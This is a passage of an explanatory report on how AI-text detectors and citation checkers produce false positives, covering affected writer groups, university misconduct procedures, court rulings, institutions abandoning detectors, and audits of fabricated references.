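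Turnitin was not part of that study, and most of the evidence about it comes from the company itself. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) notes that Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts below its 300-word minimum. According to a Bloomberg report in the AI Incident Database, the company includes extra writing by underrepresented groups in its data, and its internal tests found no false accusations of second-language students.

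The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes an instructor, Hahn, who noticed in the first spring of Turnitin's AI detector that it flagged international students far more often than others. One of them, whose paper had scored over 90% AI, immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings. Hahn had worked with another flagged student on the paper from the outline onwards. Both flags were very probably errors, but one instructor's classes can't show how common such errors were, and Turnitin has updated the model several times since.

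### Neurodivergent writers

Autistic and other neurodivergent people often say that detectors wrongly flag their writing. This seems plausible, since clinicians describe some autistic language as formal or repetitive. There are many reported cases, but very few studies have measured how often this happens.

Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per user, through OpenAI's GPT-2 detector from 2019. Some posts came from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with a similar style of post. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. To remove the effect of length, the researchers then cut about 33,000 of the longer posts to exactly 300 words, and the detector flagged 1.7% of those from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others.

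The difference is statistically significant but small, at about five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The researchers suspect the true difference is larger, because some autistic people post in general forums and some people in the autism forums aren't autistic. Both groups of posts had about the same perplexity, so predictability doesn't explain the difference. Some of the newer posts may have been written by AI.

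The bigger problem is that the tool was a free classifier from 2019, so its results are weak evidence about Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram. Results on casual posts are also weak evidence about essays. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a second free detector and got the same scores to two decimal places, which suggests it was the same model under another name.

Nobody can calculate a rate of false flags from the reported cases. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* describes Moira Olmsted, a neurodivergent student who was falsely accused, and cites students and academics who think neurodivergent writers are among those most at risk. Chambers and Kelley mention a professor accused of using AI to write emails, who attributed the accusation to being autistic. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork, with Black teenagers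 reporting it twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Teachers can make such accusations without using a detector, so these reports don't show how much detectors contribute.

Vendors are badly placed to fill the gap. According to the Bloomberg report, Turnitin doesn't train specifically on neurodivergent students' writing and has no medical histories it could use to check its error rate for them. The low averages in the admissions study don't rule out a high error rate for autistic writers, because such a small group has little effect on an average. Buyers should treat the false-positive rate of today's commercial tools for autistic writers as unknown.

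### Human text that AI has edited

So far, a false positive has meant a flag on a text that a person wrote alone. But many students and researchers now write a draft and have AI improve it, and people disagree about whether to call the result "AI-written".

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, distinguish seven definitions, five from earlier research and two of their own. Suppose a student wrote 300 words of a 400-word essay and a chatbot wrote 100. The definitions give different answers:

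- By share of the whole document, the essay is human if the cut-off is 50% AI and AI-written if the cut-off is 20%.
- By sentence, only the chatbot's sentences count as AI.
- By intent, even those sentences are acceptable if the student's prompt asked for something that the rules allow, such as corrected grammar.
- By comparison with a reference collection of human writing, it doesn't matter who produced the words, only whether similar phrases appear in the collection.

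To test detectors against these definitions, Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write more than 350 texts in an editor that logged every prompt and change. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* later ran two detectors on the 258 texts that people had written with AI, where a model had typically produced 77% of the words. Pangram's open model flagged 94.2% of them and Binoculars 34.1%, but the higher rate is better only if the buyer wants such texts flagged.

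Even very light editing by a language model can change a detector's verdict. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, took 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier and asked ten language models to polish 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of each. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of the original articles as AI-generated. It flagged 88% of them after Mistral or Gemma-3 had polished 10% of each article.

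The researchers count all of those as false positives, though a publisher that bans AI altogether would count them as correct. The "10%" is how much the model was instructed to change, and it may have changed more. Almohaimeed and colleagues discarded a polished text only if its similarity to the original was below 5%, whereas an earlier study of English texts discarded anything below 85%.

Tests on English medical writing gave similar results. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, summarise their group's test on letters to a dermatology journal. After AI had polished the letters only for readability, detectors marked 75% to 85% as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that the detectors had classed 97%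 to 100% of the originals as human and were highly confident about only 15% to 25% of the polished letters. A journal that acted only on high-confidence flags would therefore have queried far fewer authors. Du and Koga also object that the study treated authors at American institutions as native speakers, which many are not.

Second-language writers are probably now at greater risk of being flagged for AI editing than for text they wrote unaided. They have the most to gain from such editing, and in the admissions study, grammar, style and clarity improved most among international applicants after ChatGPT appeared. A detector can have the same false-positive rate for everyone and still flag these writers more often, because more of them use AI to improve their English. Whether that is unfair depends on the institution's rules. If a university permits language editing but acts on every flag,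 it will punish writers for editing that its rules allow.

A mixed verdict doesn't establish that a text was edited with AI, because detectors also give mixed verdicts to texts that no AI has touched. Pangram gave them to about 2.7% of the 2022 admissions essays, and those verdicts are wrong under any definition of AI editing.

In 2025, Pangram labeled 23.2% of essays "AI" and another 11.3% "mixed". If its false-positive rates were the same as in 2022, under 1% of the "AI" labels were wrong, but up to a quarter of the "mixed" labels may have gone to essays that people wrote without AI.

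### Headers, templates and invisible characters

A detector analyzes all the text in a file, including any that the writer didn't produce. In the admissions study, the essay files had students' details at the top and often the essay question. Converting them to plain text added stray formatting marks. The researchers had a language model remove all this, compared the versions character by character, and checked about 1,200 doubtful cases by hand.

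The cleaning changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, or 2.7% of the total, and 865 of those went from AI to non-AI. The researchers say that the labels did not change significantly, which is fair for a study of overall trends, but a changed verdict matters a great deal to an individual applicant. The 865 essays are 2.3% of the total, many times the false-positive rate of 0.1% to 0.3% that GPTZero achieved on the cleaned essays from before ChatGPT. Nobody knows how many of the 865 were really written by AI, but an admissions office that uploads raw files can't assume it will get the published error rate.

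Menus and other repeated page elements can have a similar effect, and they probably explain why false flags from Pangram's open model clustered by site in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The model's false-positive rate on pages with some English ranged from 9.0% to 12.9%, depending on how prominent the site was. The commercial Pangram 4 seems not to have this weakness, since it flagged none of the 1,593 old pages in the study's sample that the open model had flagged.

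Differences in formatting can make a detector look biased against a group. Al Ali and colleagues trained their own Czech detector, which wrongly flagged 47.6% of essays by non-native writers and 28.4% of those by native children. They noticed that the children's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but prevent a line break. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false-positive rate for the children rose to 57.6%, higher than the rate for the non-native writers. The training data had contained no non-breaking spaces, and the researchers guess that the detector had learned to treat rare characters as a sign of human writing.

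### Testing a tool on an archive of old texts

An institution can look for such differences in its own texts from before ChatGPT. The test resembles the one for setting a threshold, but its purpose is to compare groups and formats, so the institution needs to know more about each text:

1. Choose one text per writer, so that nobody's style counts several times.
2. Record the subject, type of assignment and length, and whether the writer took an English test, as far as privacy rules allow.
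3. Submit the files exactly as staff would, then again without headers, questions and references.
4. Count "AI" and "mixed" verdicts separately for each group, and note the tool's version.
5. Have a language model correct the grammar in a sample of the texts and run those too, to see how the tool treats editing that the rules permit.

The institution needs enough texts from each group. If a tool flags none of 300 essays by language-test takers, its false-positive rate for that group could still be 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 3%, the institution needs about 770 essays from each group. Comparing twenty groups will also usually produce about one "significant" difference by chance.

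The archive must also be new to the vendor. Turnitin checks its model on old student papers, so testing it on essays that once passed through its system may make it look more accurate than it is. Bloomberg avoided this by obtaining student essays through a public records request. The detectors it tested wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the essays, sometimes with near-total certainty.

Old texts can't show how many AI-written essays a tool misses, and they become less representative every year. Students now use grammar checkers that can rewrite whole sentences, and may have picked up phrases from chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used pages from before 2022 in the same way, but its statistical model allowed the detectors' error rates to change afterwards. A university has no such model, but it could add essays that current students write under supervision. These would be recent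 and certainly written by humans, though timed essays read differently from coursework.

Small groups remain the hardest to check. About 3% of Americans have an autism diagnosis, according to 2020 figures that Chambers and Kelley cite. At that rate, an archive of 5,000 essays by different students would include about 150 by students with a diagnosis. A tool that flagged none of those 150 could still have a false-positive rate of 2% for this group. To run the check at all, the university would first have to know which students had a diagnosis.

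## Deciding what to do with a flagged text

A university that knows its detector's error rates can still treat flagged students unfairly. Turnitin tells customers not to punish anyone based on the score alone, and many universities have the same rule. Whether the rule protects students depends on what other evidence staff look for and who weighs it.

### What a flag can justify

Universities commonly decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means a breach must be more likely than not. A literal reading of that standard would let a flag alone decide many cases. In the earlier example, where AI wrote 2% of 10,000 essays, 63% of the flags were right. A panel could therefore find against all 268 flagged students, even though 98 of them wrote their own essays.

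But 63% is an average, and it may be far too high for a student whose own writing the detector tends to flag as AI. The figure also depends on a guess about how many students use AI. Even a correct flag doesn't show a breach if the rules let students polish a draft with AI, and the rules are often vague. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that academics don't agree on what separates acceptable help from dishonesty.

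More evidence is easy to get and can change the odds a lot. Suppose an instructor talks to each of the 268 students within a week. Assume, for illustration, that 60% of those who used AI can't explain their essays, and that 10% of the honest students can't either, because they are nervous or forgetful.

| Result of the conversation | Used AI | Wrote the essay themselves | Share who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
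| Can't explain the essay | 102 | 10 | 91% |
| Can explain the essay | 68 | 88 | 44% |

The university now has a fairly strong case against 112 students. It should drop the cases against the other 156, even though 68 of them used AI. If it waits four months and 30% of the honest students have forgotten too much by then, the first row becomes 102 students who used AI and 29 who didn't, and the share who used AI falls to 78%.

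A flag is reason enough to have that conversation. It isn't reason enough to give the essay a zero first.

### The steps of a fair procedure

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, has published guidance on AI cases. The steps below combine the OIA's *Casework note* with lessons from the courts and from teachers who use detectors.

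1. The instructor rereads the essay and checks whether the rules for that assignment forbid the suspected use.
2. The instructor talks to the student informally, asks how they wrote the essay, and asks for notes or drafts. If the answers are plausible, the matter ends there.
3. If doubts remain, the university writes to the student, names the rule and the passages concerned, and encloses all its evidence, including the detector's report.
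4. The student gets time to reply and can bring an adviser.
5. Someone other than the accuser weighs the evidence. The university has to prove its case; the student doesn't have to disprove it.
6. The decision-maker gives written reasons, which cover the student's evidence and explain why a lighter penalty would not do.
7. Someone who had no part in the decision hears the appeal.

Mills, the California writing teacher, handles flags with an informal conversation. If a student can't discuss the essay, she asks for a rewrite instead of opening a misconduct case. The OIA also considers it good practice to respond to minor or first offences by educating the student.

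Some universities write parts of this into their rules. Adelaide University's *Academic Misconduct Procedure* bars integrity officers from cases in which they have a conflict of interest and requires them to examine each report within five working days. The deadline matters because the investigation itself does harm. Researchers who questioned 771 students at two Australian universities found that accused students suffered extreme anxiety, according to the University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*.

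### Drafts, version histories and conversations

None of the evidence in these steps is conclusive. Even a version history, a word processor's record of changes to a document, can't prove that a student's work is honest, because the student can type out an AI-written essay by hand or use an "autotyper" that enters it at human speed. Mills describes a first-year student whose document history showed him typing work that clearly wasn't his own. He admitted using AI only once he realised that the college would run his writing through a detector if he appealed.

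A missing or very short editing history is weak evidence of guilt too, since some people draft on paper or paste from another program. The OIA advises universities to explain what they think a file's metadata shows and let the student respond. Other supposed signs are weaker still. *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, Australian Catholic University's guidance for staff, lists "absence of typographical errors", but students can remove such errors with a spellchecker.

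Conversations work better, provided that someone records them accurately. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (July 2025) summarises five complaints. In one, a student had told examiners during a viva (an oral examination on the submitted work) that AI had helped write the dissertation, and the OIA found the complaint not justified. In another, the panel claimed that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the transcript and found that the student had talked about using Google to look up synonyms. The panel had also never asked for drafts, although the university's procedure said it would. The OIA let a separate finding of collusion stand.

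A viva can also test subject knowledge instead of authorship. One university gave an international student a zero because the student showed a poor understanding of the coursework in a viva held long after submission. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) upheld the student's complaint. The university had shared none of its evidence beforehand, and the examiners had asked about the subject but not about how the student had worked on the assignment.

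Panels also commonly compare an essay with the student's earlier work, which is fair only if the student can see which pieces the panel used. One panel withheld some of these pieces from an autistic student and did not properly consider the student's planning notes. The student complained to the OIA and won, and when the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct. The detector that flagged this essay had also wrongly flagged an earlier one by the same student, as one would expect if detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others.

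A panel still has to read the student's explanation when a text contains fabricated references, even though these are usually the best evidence available. One university settled a complaint after the OIA pointed out that it hadn't explained why it found the student's earlier drafts and list of correct sources unpersuasive.

The OIA says it receives few complaints of this kind, so these cases can't show how often universities make mistakes. In four of the five, though, the OIA mainly criticised how the university had handled evidence other than the score.

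### Newby v. Adelphi University

In the best-known court case, a university left out most of the steps above. Orion Newby, an autistic student, started at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. According to the Nassau County Supreme Court's *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), he submitted a history essay that November after working on it with a tutor from Adelphi's support programme for autistic students. His professor gave it a zero, met him three days later, and that same day reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%.

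The two disagree about whether Newby said in the meeting that he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. Newsday reports that the professor had other reasons, including that the essay did not sound like Newby or any other college student.

Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, which both gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. On December 3 the university's academic integrity officer notified him that he was responsible and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but its system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. The professor suggested that Newby write back to say he had not used AI. Newby's appeal went to the same officer, who rejected it two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's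 evidence sufficient.

Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding on January 28, 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Marber found that Adelphi had acted arbitrarily, meaning without a sound basis in reason or the facts, and had not substantially followed its own rules. New York courts apply these two tests to a private university's disciplinary cases instead of retrying them.

On the rational basis, Marber relied on the professor's email, which she said at a minimum undermined "the strength and substance" of the accusation. On procedure, she found that Adelphi had:

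- denied Newby the adviser that its student code promised
- failed to consider the two detector results he had submitted
- made the appeal meaningless by giving it to the officer who had decided the case

Marber did not rule on who wrote the essay or on whether Turnitin is accurate, although Adelphi had defended the detector in court papers as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to Newsday. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* is therefore mistaken in reporting that the court found he had not used AI to cheat. The ruling also doesn't make the two 0% scores good evidence, because a family can try many detectors and submit only the favourable results. The officer might reasonably have given the scores little weight, but he had to consider them.

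The first part of the ruling is narrow because few accusers will send an email like that. A university with the same Turnitin score and a firmer professor might well have shown a rational basis. The procedural findings apply more widely, at least to universities that promise students an adviser and an appeal. But the New York Supreme Court is a trial court, despite its name, so other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

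A federal case from October 2025, Yang v. Neprash, had the opposite outcome. A doctoral student sued University of Minnesota officials after the university expelled him for allegedly using AI in an exam. The law firm Steptoe reports that the professor had relied on differences from the student's earlier writing and on ideas the course hadn't covered, not on a detector. The court dismissed the suit because the student had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. The penalty was far heavier than a workshop, but the procedure was much better. *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), from the law firm LCW, concludes from the Newby case that someone uninvolved in the original decision should hear the appeal.

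Few students could afford to do what Newby did. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs and thought it worthwhile because a second offence could have meant expulsion. Marber did not grant Newby's request for tuition and costs.

### "Not the sole basis"

Turnitin responds to cases like this by saying that customers have misused the score. Its website warns that the detector may misidentify text and shouldn't be the only basis for action against a student, and a spokeswoman told Newsday that it is "one, but not the only, tool" for educators. Turnitin is right that the score isn't enough evidence by itself, but staff at several universities have relied on it despite having such a rule.

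Washington State University already required supporting evidence for a detector result when it cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis, the vice provost, reports that the university's hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in 33% of all AI cases between 2023 and 2025 because the accuser had submitted a detector result without supporting evidence.

The 33% is the share of cases reaching a board that the rules did not allow to succeed. Davis doesn't say how many cases there were. The figure isn't a false-positive rate, because the boards did not find that the students in those cases had written their own work, and some may have used AI. The rule protected these students, but only after an accusation and a hearing.

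Davis had reasons besides the hearing figures and the estimate of 1,485 wrong flags discussed earlier. He describes growing distress and anger among accused students, and points out that only instructors could see the report, so students couldn't raise a problem before the instructor did.

Faculty members complained in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) that the university cancelled the tool mid-semester without consulting them and justified this largely by uses it had already banned. Some had responded to a flag by comparing the essay with the student's earlier writing, especially in online courses. The faculty have a point, because the university could have kept the tool and rejected any case without a second piece of evidence, although someone would have had to check every referral.

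The same problem occurred on a larger scale at Australian Catholic University (ACU). Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports on internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU called the figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, or around 1,500 cases if the internal total is right. Neither number measures how many students a detector wrongly accused, because the 6,000 includes other kinds of misconduct and students who had cheated, and a dismissal can mean either innocence or weak evidence.

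ACU's guidance required staff to add other evidence to every AI referral. The university says it immediately dismissed any case based on Turnitin alone, but emails and documents that Bergin describes indicate that it regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. Both could be true if ACU made accusations based on the score and dropped them later. It took six months to clear one nursing student, whose transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs. A paramedic student with a score of 84% asked for further evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

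Integrity officers also asked students for notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, a practice ACU says it has ended. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

The University of Melbourne has kept the detector and says the detector's report alone can't support an allegation. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by the student magazine Farrago, describes a student whom the university accused four months after submission because of inconsistent referencing and a score above 50%. At a five-minute hearing, staff asked only why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the case the following week. The student union's advocates say staff training and new policies have improved matters since 2025.

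A rule that requires more evidence only works if someone has time to look for it, and lack of time probably explains the gap between rule and practice. A Melbourne tutor told Farrago that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper investigation takes about two hours.

Turnitin's reply is also weak because a teacher who has just seen a score of 100% is more likely to find the essay's style suspicious, so the "other evidence" may mostly reflect the score. To avoid this, the teacher could write down any doubts about the essay before opening the detector's report.

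### Universities that stopped, and some that didn't

Washington State was following a trend. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (AFP, 2026) reports that American universities are turning away from the tools, and Davis names six large research universities, including UC Berkeley and Michigan State, that had already banned Turnitin's detector in integrity cases. In South Africa, the University of Cape Town announced that it would stop using AI detectors in October 2025 (Nozulela, *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin’s AI Score*, 2025). The University of the Free State is stopping in all its faculties, according to *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties* (Nova News).

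Canada's University of Waterloo switched off Turnitin's detector in September 2025 because of its cost, bias and unreliability. *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (University of Waterloo, 2025) reports that when staff tested the tool, it more than once scored human text as 100% AI. The university also concluded that no available product can effectively identify AI text. That conclusion is too strong, because Pangram and GPTZero caught much of the plainly prompted AI text in the tests described earlier.

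The University of New England in Australia turned off Turnitin's AI indicator in February 2026 because it now lets students use AI freely in "learning tasks" and holds its "assurance tasks" under controlled conditions.

After a pilot and 13 staff workshops in spring 2026, Arcadia University in Pennsylvania decided to keep Turnitin's tool as "a starting point, not a final verdict". It suspended the service in June because of Turnitin's new terms, rather than the tool's accuracy. The terms included a permanent licence to use student papers in developing Turnitin's products.

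British universities have mostly kept their detectors. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) criticises them for not following Waterloo or Australia's Curtin University, which stopped using detectors in January 2026. Aformeziem wants them to stop using detector results as primary evidence until the tools have been independently validated. In reply to a reader, Aformeziem concedes that oral examinations and staged submissions take more staff time per student, and that this is why universities turned to software.

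Dropping the detector also doesn't stop students from using AI to do their assessments. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites research for England's higher education regulator that drew on 335 people, 244 of them staff and the rest students, at 127 or more institutions. It concluded that students do much of their assessed work without supervision, and that AI lets them produce good answers to many of these tasks while barely engaging with the material. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work.

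### Judging without a detector

Teachers who give up detectors will still suspect some students, and their suspicions are less accurate than the software. The admissions officers in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* rated essays from 1 ("very likely human") to 6 ("very likely AI") and achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.75. This is the 70% chance, mentioned earlier, of rating the AI essay in a pair as the more suspicious one, with ties counted as half:

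$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{AI}} > s_{\text{human}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{AI}} = s_{\text{human}})$$

Here $s_{\text{AI}}$ is the rating of a randomly chosen AI-written essay, and $s_{\text{human}}$ is the rating of a randomly chosen human-written one. Perfect separation would give 1.

Other figures in the study, unlike the AUC, show how many honest applicants the officers would have accused. Among essays the officers rated 4 to 6, the "AI" side of the scale, GPTZero classed 67.8% as AI, and among those rated 1 to 3, it classed 70.4% as human. If exactly half the essays were AI-written, the officers gave ratings of 4 to 6 to about 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones.

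A suspicion from these officers therefore only about doubles the odds that AI wrote an essay, whereas a flag from the example tool with a 1% false-positive rate multiplies them by 85. If AI had written 10% of the essays, about four in five of the officers' suspicions would have been wrong. (These figures again treat GPTZero's verdicts as the truth.)

Davis cites a study in which experts who regularly use AI outperformed novices at identifying AI-generated text, but notes that even experts can have false-positive rates of 4% or more. Washington State therefore doesn't accept suspicion as proof either.

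Suspicion can also harm a writer when the reader never voices it. In the admissions study, the more strongly an officer suspected AI use, the lower they rated the essay's quality, even after the researchers adjusted for its measured quality and GPTZero's verdict. GPTZero's verdict had no measurable effect of its own on the rating. So an applicant who wrote unaided but sounded like a chatbot was probably marked down about as much as one who used a chatbot. Part of the link between suspicion and ratings could be due to some weakness in the essays that the researchers didn't measure, which might both arouse suspicion and lower the rating.

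In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each AI-written essay reduced an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, although the admissions office ran no detector and had no process for enforcing its ban. Nobody told those applicants they were under suspicion, so they couldn't respond. Unlike with a reader's private hunch, a university can measure a detector's error rate on old essays and show the student the score.

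This is the best argument for keeping a detector, but it holds only if the university measures the error rate and shows the score. Mills comes close to meeting these conditions. She tells students in her syllabus that she uses Turnitin, that it makes mistakes and that she won't entirely trust it. Students who object can discuss their essay with her instead. She had opposed detectors for two years before she began using one in online courses, where she couldn't watch students write.

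None of the students who answered her anonymous survey opposed detection, despite the many wrong flags that autumn, though she acknowledges that some may not have trusted the anonymity. She found the extra meetings stressful, but several led to good discussions of an essay, which she would not have had otherwise. An instructor paid for 30 minutes per essay would have little time for such meetings.

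### Magazines, publishers and platforms

Editors face the same uncertainty with fewer obligations to the writer. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client emailed her to say that multiple detectors had flagged it. McGraw replied that she had written it all herself and didn't press the matter. The client hired someone else, and told NPR they had based the decision on experience and fit. McGraw was paid for her samples but believes she lost the job because of the flags, though she had no way to find out and nobody to appeal to.

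That several detectors agreed may mean very little. In May 2026 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* gives the share of each article that the tool attributed to AI:

| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% |
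| Grammarly | 0% | 9% |
| ZeroGPT | 5.3% | 76.3% |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% |

ZeroGPT and Sidekicker.ai both attributed more than half of the text to AI in four of the ten articles, including an obituary of Joan Didion. A client who used those two would have seen "multiple" detectors flag the same human-written work. The test is too small to show that the other three detectors are reliable, since a perfect result on ten texts rules out only error rates above about 26%.

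Some editors do struggle with the volume of submissions. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when it temporarily closed to new ones. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told NPR that his workload has risen by about 30%. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He says submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation."

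Clarke's rule protects a writer's reputation, and a magazine that rejects most submissions has no obligation to hear a writer's defense. But a writer whom a detector wrongly flags will never find out, and may get repeated unexplained rejections if several magazines use the same tool.

A publisher has more responsibility for a work once it has accepted it. In May 2026, readers found that Pangram scored one of the five winning stories of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize as 100% AI-generated. The Commonwealth Foundation and *Granta*, which had published the story, stood by it and pointed out that detectors are imperfect. They are, but that is a weak reason to dismiss this score, because Pangram has rarely scored human prose this way in independent tests. Drafts and a conversation with the author would be better evidence than either the score or the fact that detectors make mistakes.

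Hachette pulled the novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use. Friedman, who writes about the book trade, notes that the first evidence came from readers who had analysed the text, and that the publisher acted only after *The New York Times* published an article.

The Authors Guild wants publishers to disclose how they screen, track their tools' accuracy, and give authors a full chance to defend themselves. It argues that cancelling a contract based solely on a detector result or an accusation would be a material breach. But the Guild represents authors, and a court would look at what the contract says about AI and the publisher's right to withdraw. The Guild offers legal assistance to members who face false accusations. Freelancers without a contract have little to enforce. Substack's writers have somewhat more control, since they can remove a scan they dispute.

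Some writers try to avoid flags by changing how they write. McGraw has given up em dashes, avoids certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping that inconsistency will look human. This may not help much, because detectors weigh patterns across a whole text, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR. Keeping dated drafts would protect her better.

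## Checking whether references exist

A suspicious reference is easier to judge than a suspicious essay, because anyone can look for the cited work. But reference checkers wrongly flag real references far more often than the best text detectors flag human prose, and a paper often has 40 or more references that could be flagged. Reviewers can use the checkers to decide which references to look up, but the checkers are much too unreliable to justify rejecting a paper without a human check.

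### From bibliography to verdict

Most checkers follow roughly these steps:

1. Extract each entry from the bibliography and split it into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference) and year.
2. Search scholarly databases for the title, or look up an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code for a publication.
3. Compare the title, authors and sometimes the venue with the closest record.
4. Search the web for whatever is still missing.
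5. Send the remaining entries to a person.

Errors begin when software extracts references from a PDF. The file stores how a page looks, so the software has to guess where the list of authors ends and the title begins. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn describe Hallucinator, an open-source checker they built and ran as chairs of two computer science conferences. None of the PDF tools they tried could extract references reliably, so they wrote their own rules for 20 citation formats.

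Errors in extracting references can ruin an audit. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of PDFs, and found that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged. Of those 939, 208 were probably scraps of tables and captions, and more than a hundred others were flagged because the PDF conversion had lost a space and joined a DOI to the text after it. The first audit's software had also extracted no references from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated ones.

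The next set of errors comes from the databases, none of which covers everything. Hallucinator can query nine sources and still miss technical reports, or papers from some publishers in law and the social sciences. Google Scholar has the widest coverage but blocks automated searches, so Hallucinator gives the user a link to check by hand. Databases can also be offline, as OpenAlex, a large free index, was on the day of one conference's deadline. A checker should then report "not checked", but İlter notes that some tools treat every unanswered query as a possible fabrication.

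The rule for combining databases greatly affects how many real references are wrongly flagged. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared two rules using the same databases. Flagging a reference when any one database lacked it wrongly flagged 73% of real references, while requiring the databases to agree that it was missing cut this to 5%. Either rule can still wrongly flag very new papers, because databases take time to add them.

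Real references can also fail the title comparison. Authors translate foreign titles into English, papers change titles between preprint and publication, and some databases leave out subtitles. Looser matching avoids these errors but lets more fabricated references through. The software classed eight of İlter's 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Two had a real paper's identifier with invented authors and an altered title, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them.

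A web search can find reports, blog posts and software that scholarly databases omit, but a web match is weaker evidence that a reference exists. Hallucinator labels references matched this way "found on the Web" to distinguish them from verified ones. The web also contains fabricated references that other people have copied. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent paper that had a Google Scholar entry with 43 citations. The checker in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't accept a mention in another paper's bibliography as proof that a work exists.

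An author accused of inventing a reference can usually settle the matter by sending a copy of the work.

### Forty references, forty chances of a wrong flag

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Their first database search found no match for 4.9% of references. Removing entries that weren't academic works reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%. They then searched for the remaining references on Google Scholar through an outside service.

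Suppose a conference uses a checker that stops after the first search and wrongly flags 5% of real references. A paper with 40 real references then has an 87% chance of at least one false flag, by the same formula as for a student who submits many essays:

$$1-(1-0.05)^{40} \approx 0.87$$

The table applies the formula to 20,000 honest papers with 40 references each.

| False-positive rate per reference | Honest papers flagged | Number out of 20,000 |
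|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | about 17,400 |
| 1% | 33% | about 6,600 |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | about 780 |
| 0.025% | 1.0% | about 200 |

As with essays, wrong flags will cluster in some papers, so fewer honest papers would get a wrong flag than the table shows. A historian who cites old German books may get ten, while a machine-learning researcher who cites recent conference papers gets none.

### How many references are fabricated?

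The share of flags that are right also depends on the base rate. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing the share of unmatched references with its level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the increase amounted to:

- 0.39% of references on arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review
- 0.21% on bioRxiv, a similar site for biology
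- 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities
- 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles

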